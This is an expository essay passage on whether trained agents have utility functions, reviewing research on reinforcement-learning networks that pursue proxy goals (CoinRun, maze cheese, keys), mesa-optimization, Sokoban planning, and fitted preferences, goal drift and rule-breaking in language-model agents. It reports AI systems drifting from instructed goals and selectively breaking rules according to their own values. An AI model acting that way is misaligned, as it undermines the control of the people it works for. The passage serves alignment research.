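Another difficulty is where to stop dividing agents into smaller agents. If every agent is a coalition of agents, the theory only ever explains agency in terms of more agency. If some agents aren't coalitions, the theory needs a separate account of them. A bacterium would be a natural place to stop, since its parts don't seem to have goals that they could misreport to one another.

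### Who does the comparing?

The council's members describe its decisions as being about things like schools and clinics. If the council learns about a new school only from an inspector's reports, false reports will satisfy it for a while. But if members discover the fraud and send someone to the site, that is good evidence that they wanted the school, not just favorable reports. Whether the council is consistent depends on its voting rule, and a utility function is a useful summary only if the function's weights stay stable. Otherwise, the members' rankings and the chair's agenda predict its decisions better. The council clearly has a mechanism for comparing outcomes, because its members describe the options to one another and argue about them, and the minutes may record the comparison.

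The market for fruit has no such mechanism. Pia and Abe each compare baskets, but nobody compares or pursues the totals in the bottom row of the table. Those totals can be inconsistent even when every shopper is consistent. Attributing a utility function to the market is a useful simplification in special cases, such as a population with identical tastes that don't change with income. In general, it is safer to predict what each kind of shopper will buy and add up the results.

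A chain of students is easier to predict than the market. We can predict it well with the short description "it will find faster wheels", without knowing how the students think. But we couldn't have learned from that description that an inherited theory narrows the search, because that depends on what happens in each student's head. The choices along a chain are also fairly consistent, since each student was paid by the same rule. However, each student compares only a few wheels that they have seen or can imagine, and the first student never sees the wheel that the fifth one builds.

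## Small networks trained by reinforcement learning

The students who built wheels knew that faster wheels would earn them more money. Reinforcement learning also rewards good results, but the system being trained may have no information about the reward. That system is usually a neural network, a long formula that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a move in a game. A training program gives the results a numerical score, called the reward, and uses it to adjust numbers in the formula, called weights. Small networks are unusually good test cases for the physical-outcome model because the experimenters know exactly what they rewarded and can read or change any number inside the network.

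### What a reward does to a network

Imagine a network with a single weight, w, that moves a figure right with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise moves it left. At first w is 0, so both moves are equally likely. The figure goes right and earns a reward of 10, when the training program expected 5. A common family of methods, called policy gradients, then changes the weight by

Δw = α × (R − b) × d(log p)/dw,

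where R is the reward, b is the expected reward, p is the probability of the move the network made, and α sets the size of the steps. The last factor is 0.5 here, so if α is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of going right rises to 56%. If the reward had been 0, the probability would have fallen to 44%.

A real network has millions of weights, and the program adjusts them all in this way. The program's formula includes the reward, but the network doesn't receive it as input. The networks in the experiments below receive only a picture or a map of the game, unlike the reinforcement-learning agent with the delusion box, which observed its reward.

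The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a network's computations and is not, in general, what the trained network pursues. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot to put trash in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that got the trash into the bin, such as those for recognizing and grabbing trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to press it, because training never strengthened a computation aimed at the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

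Training selects networks that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Another argument for expecting networks to seek reward relies on theorems that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the highest possible reward. Turner says the conditions of these theorems don't hold for real robots, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

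Turner later noted that his essay is about policy gradients and that its argument is weaker for some other methods. *when is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction does compare outcomes by reward. Turner allowed that training on many different tasks might favour computations about reward, because reward is common to tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agreed that trained systems are not reward seekers just by definition, but thought it quite possible that this description would turn out to fit them well.

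Turner is right about the definition. Whether a particular kind of training produces reward optimizers is an empirical question. It can't be settled with the experiments below, because their games offer no way to get the reward without doing what the experimenters rewarded. But when several things accompany the reward, the experiments can show which of them a network learns to follow.

### Searching for a goal or following habits

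A network may reliably reach its goal without representing or comparing any outcomes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The training program is an optimizer, since it searches for good weights. The network it produces might be one too, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective a mesa-objective.

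In one example, a network earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The network might plan routes to doors, plan routes to red things, or simply turn towards any red patch in view without planning. Any of these could do well in training. An experimenter can identify a network that plans routes to doors by painting the doors blue and adding red objects that aren't doors. To distinguish the other two, the experimenter could put a red object behind a wall, so that the passage leading towards it is a dead end. A network that plans routes to red things would go around, while one that simply turns towards red would probably get stuck.

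Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence, so finding a search inside a network would not establish that the network has a utility function.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the figure still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

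The figure sometimes picks up the coin anyway, because the coin is in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that when the experiment was repeated, the trained network got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained network may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

A little variety in the coin's position during training changes the result. Langosco and colleagues found that the networks pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), then trained a network with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, which was enough for it to find coins anywhere.

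Either "go right" or "reach the wall" could be the goal that explains the original result. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The figure went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

They also looked at the critic, the network's second output, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training program uses this estimate as the expected reward, b. The output that chooses the moves is called the actor. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate typically peaked just before the figure reached the wall, yet the figure kept going.

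The critic gives a number to every situation, so it closely resembles a utility function, but its numbers affect the network's moves only through training. After training, the actor chooses moves without them. Anyone who treated the critic as the network's utility function would conclude that the network prefers to stand by the wall, and would mispredict what it does next.

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Pursuing yellow things and pursuing lines would have earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which the network would pursue afterward.

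In the other, a network was rewarded in training for opening chests with keys, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

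A figure that heads for the old position of a goal is almost certainly an agent by the test in *Agents and Devices*. But Langosco and colleagues point out that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. A network could run right and jump over obstacles without searching through plans.

### Cheese or the corner

In the same project, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to solve mazes with a piece of cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, studied how this network works in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They first looked at its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. Always guessing that the network would reach the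 cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4%.

One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the team controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. This would be odd if the network were weighing the cheese against the length of the trip, because only the walking distance affects how long the trip takes. Cheese behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line and twenty on foot. Mini and colleagues concluded that the sight of nearby cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

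The team then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through its calculation, the network produces 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the network's choices, the team replaced their contents with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

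They could also redirect the network by setting a single number in one channel to +5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. This worked better for places close to the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so other parts of the network must respond to cheese too.

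In another experiment, the team recorded the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference, which they called the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect.

If the network gave cheese and the corner values on a common scale, and the vectors adjusted those values, we would expect each vector to work in both directions. Mini and colleagues suggest, more simply, that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may change what the network detects rather than the value it gives the cheese. The 11 channels also mark where the cheese is now. The team found parts of a mechanism that steers towards cheese, but no calculation that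 compares being at the cheese with being in the corner.

### Plans in a network without a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a figure pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The figure can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well, although nobody built a planner into it. The network repeats its internal calculation several times before each move, and it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move. This behaviour looked like planning, but a large collection of habits might have produced it.

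In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this type on 250 million moves. They then tested whether they could use its internal numbers for each square to predict the direction from which the figure would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. For each prediction they trained a probe, a simple formula with only 160 adjustable numbers. The probes predicted both directions far better than similar formulas that used only the visible board.

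Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, it first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. When the team made the figure wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of calculation, the routes matched the figure's later moves more closely.

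The team also tested whether the routes controlled the moves. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's internal numbers to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size in random directions:

| Layer changed | Figure walks the long way | Same, random change | Box goes the long way | Same, random change |
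|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network represents moves it hasn't made yet and that these representations guide its actions. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network abandoned a bad route. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different architecture and in a network that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

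### What a general agent has to know

The Sokoban network has only one task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then reach the door", or a choice between such sequences. The agent takes a goal as an input, along with what has happened so far, and chooses an action. The theorem assumes that:

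- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The agent can see the whole state and always has at least two possible actions.
- The probabilities of moving between states never change.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

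√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, the mouse on the icy floor goes right 75% of the time when it tries to. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: step on a blue mat and then succeed in going right at most k times in 100 attempts, or step on a green mat and then succeed more than k times. A competent mouse will choose green if k is 50 and blue if k is 90. The experimenter can infer how slippery the floor is from the value of k at which the mouse switches.

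If δ is 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 20 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, 6 points for 101 steps and 2 points for 1,001. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals it must reach on the next step, its behaviour need not reveal anything about P, even if the agent is perfect.

They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's last condition. The estimates were still good on average, and improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same weakness in the theory. Because general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, it derives a separate guarantee for each transition between states.

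A model of the world in this sense is a set of probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues make clear that the agent need not use it to plan. The model isn't a utility function, because it contains no information about which states are better. The mouse steps on whichever mat suits the goal it has been given. The same model would serve equally well if the experimenter told the mouse to avoid the kitchen instead of reaching it.

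Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with planning and with the methods for inferring goals from behaviour. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and the methods for inferring goals use a model and a policy to find a goal. The theorem uses a goal and a policy to find a model, so it assumes that the goal is given. It also assumes a given list of states, which was the source of the diamond maximizer's problem. The theorem is good evidence that a very capable and flexible agent has learned a great deal about how its world works, but an agent that pursues any goal it is given has no fixed ranking of outcomes.

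### What the networks pursue

Moving the coin and opening the wall tested the CoinRun network in the same way that the candle under the strip tested the thermostat, and showed that the network pursued movement to the right. The network with the chests pursued keys, including pictures of them. Movement to the right and keys were features of the games that happened to accompany the reward. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test on the Sokoban network, because Bush and colleagues changed its routes but not the goal of those routes.

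Moving right is a consistent goal, but the maze network's choices don't fit a single ranking of cheese and corner, because they depend on how close the cheese looks. We could make the choices consistent by counting the view from the fork as part of the outcome, but even predictions based on the team's three distances were wrong for more than one choice in six.

Attributing a goal to the CoinRun network gains us very little, because "it wants to be as far right as possible" is no shorter than "it keeps going right". Doing so is more useful for the Sokoban network, because "it gets the boxes onto the targets" predicts where the boxes will end up in thousands of puzzles the network has never seen, and no list of habits that short would do the same. Reading the network's plan still helps to predict which box it will push to which target.

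That plan is the clearest case so far, outside animals, of a mechanism that represents the outcomes a system is about to cause. It falls short of a utility function because the network only has to find a route that works. Nothing in Sokoban happens by chance, so the experiment couldn't show how the network would choose between a safe route to three targets and a risky route to four.

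## Language models and the preferences they report

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and usually trained further to answer as a helpful assistant. Unlike the Sokoban network, it can answer questions about whether it would prefer a safe route or a risky one. Its answers look like the preferences in the VNM theorem, so researchers can check whether a utility function fits them. They then have to find out whether the function predicts anything besides the model's other answers.

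### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Its answers varied, so they repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

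They then assumed that an outcome x has a slightly different utility each time the model considers it, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose every variance is ½, so that the denominator is 1. A model chooses a horse over a kayak 69% of the time, and a kayak over $10 84% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, the horse's utility is 0.5 higher than the kayak's, and the kayak's is 1 higher than that of $10. If we set the utility of $10 to 0, the kayak's is 1 and the horse's is 1.5. The model should choose the horse over $10 with probability Φ(1.5), or 93%. If it usually chose the $10 instead, its preferences would be cyclic and no set of utilities would fit all three comparisons.

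The real fit also estimates a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, so it has 1,000 adjustable numbers. But 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a good fit is far from guaranteed. Mazeika and colleagues asked about a sample of the pairs and tested the fitted utilities on answers they had held back.

They did this with more than 20 models, from one with half a billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fit improved steadily with size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic. They also asked about gambles. If $100 is at 2 on a model's scale and $0 is at −1, an even chance of either should be at 0.5. The gap between this average and the gamble's own fitted utility was smaller in more capable models. The method did not guarantee this result, because it set the scale using how erratically the models chose, not using gambles.

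Some of the fitted utilities were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that ten lives in the United States were worth roughly one in Japan, although the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Such rates can be calculated because the utility of saving N lives in a given country closely followed the curve a × ln(N) + b. For example, if a is 1 for two countries and their values of b differ by 2.3, then ten lives in the country with the lower b are worth one in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

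These utility functions take sentences as inputs. The fit assigns a number to "You receive a kayak" without anyone having to decide what physical event would make that sentence true of a language model. GPT-4o cannot use a kayak, and nobody delivers one when it picks that option. Jeffrey's theory also assigns values to propositions instead of physical states, but it requires the agent to act on those values.

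### Wording, order and forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and phrasings of the question, and after long passages of unrelated software code. The utilities stayed strongly correlated throughout, which is good evidence that they depend mostly on the meaning of the outcomes rather than their exact wording.

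The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit for many models.

That interpretation is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about how the model chooses, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer such assumptions from choices alone. A model with a preferential gap, like the trader who couldn't compare the egg with the wedding album, might also answer "A" every time. A forced choice between two fixed options can't distinguish a gap from indifference, so it can't establish that the model's preferences are complete.

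Other experiments have found that a model that ranks options consistently may still give inconsistent dollar amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for a flight listed at $250, and at most $400 for another listed at $280. The first flight leaves her $50 better off and the second $120, so the price of the second could rise by $70 before she became indifferent. If the model gives $20 when asked directly for that rise, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

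Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to separate this kind of conflict from random variation. They found large, persistent inconsistencies in six models' answers to questions about flights, apartments and hotels. This shows that a model can produce sensible-looking valuations without deriving them from a single stored scale. However, the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results don't show that a model's own preferences are equally inconsistent.

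Context can also change a model's choice between the same two products. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt contained a cue associated with pleasure rather than a practical one. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, which may be reasonable because a treat serves a different purpose. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account increased premium choices by 36%, and it is harder to see why the payment method should change which product is better.

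### When an improvement loses

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes should also still fit if the list changes slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each to make seven-step "ladders". A ladder about free speech, for instance, might run from a country that tolerates private grumbling to one that protects every peaceful protest. They compared each step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

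If a model chooses the fourth step over some unrelated statement, it should choose the fifth step over that statement at least as often. Ajavi and colleagues counted how often a model's preference for the ladder never fell from one step to the next:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
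| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average over all 16 configurations tested was 59.5%. The models generally understood the ladders, since they chose the better step 97.3% of the time when directly comparing two steps of the same ladder. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller "mini" version in both columns, which counts against the idea that consistency simply comes with size. Letting a GPT-5.4 model reason before answering helped more than making it larger.

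This test is strict, since a single reversal between neighbouring steps counts as a failure. If a model were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring steps, the better one would score lower by chance about 44% of the time. But Ajavi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer and report that most choices were close to unanimous, so chance probably explains only some of the failures.

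The choices were still far from random. A simple formula based on the step and the comparison statement usually predicted held-back choices correctly. Given one case where the model chose the ladder and one where it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the steps were shuffled. A utility function therefore captures the general direction of a model's choices but misses many of the details. The details fit worst for religion and personal freedom, where Ajavi and colleagues suspect the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from.

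### Offering a model what it prefers

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles they state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences. In one test of conduct, they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers were still only reports of what the models would do.

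Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted utilities affect how well a model works. They first repeated the fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using policies and numbers of people or animals saved as the outcomes. The original finding replicated well, with the fitted utilities correctly predicting an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

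They then told each model that it was in a competition to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman made other changes to the prompt to check that the quality of the work could move at all:

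| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to perform well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result would be weak evidence on its own, because a perfect maximizer with no reason to save effort writes as well as it can for any outcome it prefers to nothing, however it ranks that outcome. But the appeal to perform well improved the models' writing, so they had not been writing as well as they could. They also wrote no better for highly ranked outcomes than for a similar prompt that offered no outcome, even when the prize was a thousand human lives.

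Zhou and Ackerman changed what good writing would lead to, much as Kenton and colleagues moved the cheese in their experiment, and the writing stayed the same. The models might have doubted that the sponsor was real, but they weren't ignoring the prize altogether, because harmful outcomes did make a difference. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful causes, which may be enough to explain that result. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate the models. This seems right for the preferences and tasks they tested, though they left out the strongest models available because of the cost.

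Preferences affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' refusals and donation advice matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Refusals and advice are closer to the original questions because they also require the model to judge an option.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with their choices in games. It fits preferences to a model's answers and uses them to predict its choices in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

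### Keeping a goal through a long task

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act, for example by editing files or placing trades, and feeds the results back to it as text. Its instructions usually state a goal, and researchers call a gradual departure from that goal "goal drift". *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates drift over more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It reports that every agent tested drifted more on long tasks that required adapting and in environments that pushed it toward a competing goal.

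Newer agents resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and recent ones mostly kept to that goal when pushed towards another. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift, even though the instructions were still there and only the earlier part of the record had changed.

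An agent's values may also affect which instructions it follows. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow while they added features to software. The agents broke some rules much more readily than others, and this appeared to depend partly on how well the rule fit the model's values, as well as on pressure and the length of the record. If that is correct, a model's values can affect its conduct even though the prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's competition didn't. The values may affect which instructions the model breaks without giving it a goal for the task.

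### Does capability bring consistency?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had proposed the opposite in a 2023 essay, arguing that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He reasoned that pursuing a single goal severely constrains a system, and that the constraint gets harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex.

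He tested the theory by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them made a list of 60 machine learning models, living things, famous people and organizations. Five people then ranked everything on the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain each one's behaviour. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

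Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and cautions that people may have understood the question differently, since their rankings of coherence varied widely. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how coherent crows and anemones are, though it shows that the idea appeals to people who study brains and machines.

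Three years later he and others measured the errors of language models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had each model answer the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes average out completely scores 1.

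In their coding tasks, suppose a model's program passes a certain test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. If the model improves from passing 60% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 even though the model's behaviour has become more dependable, because the measure describes only the errors that remain.

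This quirk doesn't explain the main finding, which is that errors become more incoherent when models reason longer or take more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on science questions and other tasks. Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent. For example, a model that always passes one test and always fails another has the same average score as a model that passes each half the time, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5.

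The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance.

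Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But variance in a system's errors doesn't show that it has no goal. An archer with an unsteady hand misses in a different direction each time while still aiming at the target. Hägele and colleagues interpret the bowl experiment as showing that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to keep moving towards it, which describes a system with a goal and poor control.

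Results on averaging support the same reply. When Hägele and colleagues combined groups of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias didn't change. A system that can compare several attempts before acting would therefore behave much more consistently without acquiring any new goal. Hägele and colleagues point out that many actions can't be undone and repeated, which limits where this method can be used.

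Bias is measured relative to the answer the experimenters wanted. A model that pursued some other goal by varied means could give very different answers and still reach the same outcome. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where it does, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

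Sohl-Dickstein's essay also allows that a more intelligent system might be less coherent but more effective. For example, a system that applies 40% of its 30 units of ability to its goal is less coherent than one that applies 60% of its 10 units, but it applies twice as much ability, 12 units rather than 6.

The findings about size conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues measured short answers about which of two sentences is better, while Hägele and colleagues measured mistakes in long pieces of work. A large model could easily have a more orderly ranking of sentences than a small one and still fail less predictably on hard problems. Ajavi and colleagues challenge the claim that consistency grows with size more directly, because they used the same kind of question as Mazeika and colleagues and many of the same outcomes.

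### Whose preferences are they?

A language model can report different preferences depending on whom it is told to be. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer as different politicians and fitted a utility function to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The network's weights were the same each time, so the utility functions depended on the assigned persona as well as the network.

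Perhaps the preferences belong to the character that a model presents by default. Ajavi and colleagues describe two views of such characters from earlier research. One is that they are role-play that a network learns from its training text. The other is based on evidence that they correspond to stable patterns inside the network, which affect many kinds of behaviour. Both can be true, because a network may play one character very consistently and still be able to play others.

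Training after the prediction stage seems to make the default character more consistent. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed the ladder test 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the version trained further. The comparison isn't exact, because Ajavi and colleagues scored the first version by its probabilities for each answer. Further training can also replace a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

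When a model works as an agent, the character it plays is not enough to explain what it pursues. The trading agent pursued profit because its instructions said to, and something another agent wrote could make it stop. Predicting its trades requires knowing the network, the instructions, the tools and the record so far. An experimenter can find out what each contributes by changing one and keeping the rest the same. If a preference survives new instructions and a new record but disappears when the network is retrained, it makes sense to attribute it to the trained model. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured survived a long record of software work, but a single sentence assigning a different character could change them.

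### What the answers are about

The translations suggest that a model's stated preferences are about the meanings of sentences. To show that they are also about the outcomes those sentences describe, the model would have to act differently when its actions could bring those outcomes about, which it didn't do in Zhou and Ackerman's competition. A trading agent's choices are directed at the profits shown in its simulation, which are closer to physical outcomes than sentence meanings are. But the agent pursues those profits mostly because someone told it to.

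One ranking fits most of a model's answers, including many about gambles, but fails on many small improvements. The answers are most consistent within one character and one kind of question. But in Ford and colleagues' experiment, different ways of asking about the same offers gave conflicting dollar values.

The fitted utilities summarize a model's answers very compactly. A few hundred numbers predict choices between thousands of pairs, which nobody could predict by reading the model's billions of weights. A description such as "it answers as a considerate, well-read assistant would" might do nearly as well and be much shorter, though it would probably miss the odd exchange rates between countries. An agent's instructions usually describe its conduct in a task more briefly and accurately than its fitted utilities do.

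Something inside these networks tracks the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a network's internal numbers as it processed the description, and in larger models the formulas did almost as well as the original fit. Hayden and Niv's objection to value signals in monkeys' brains applies here too, because the internal numbers could reflect something that merely accompanies preference, such as how pleasant the sentence sounds. An experimenter could test this by changing the number a language model seems to assign to an outcome, much as Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's routes, and checking whether this alters only the model's answer or also the work it does to bring that outcome about.
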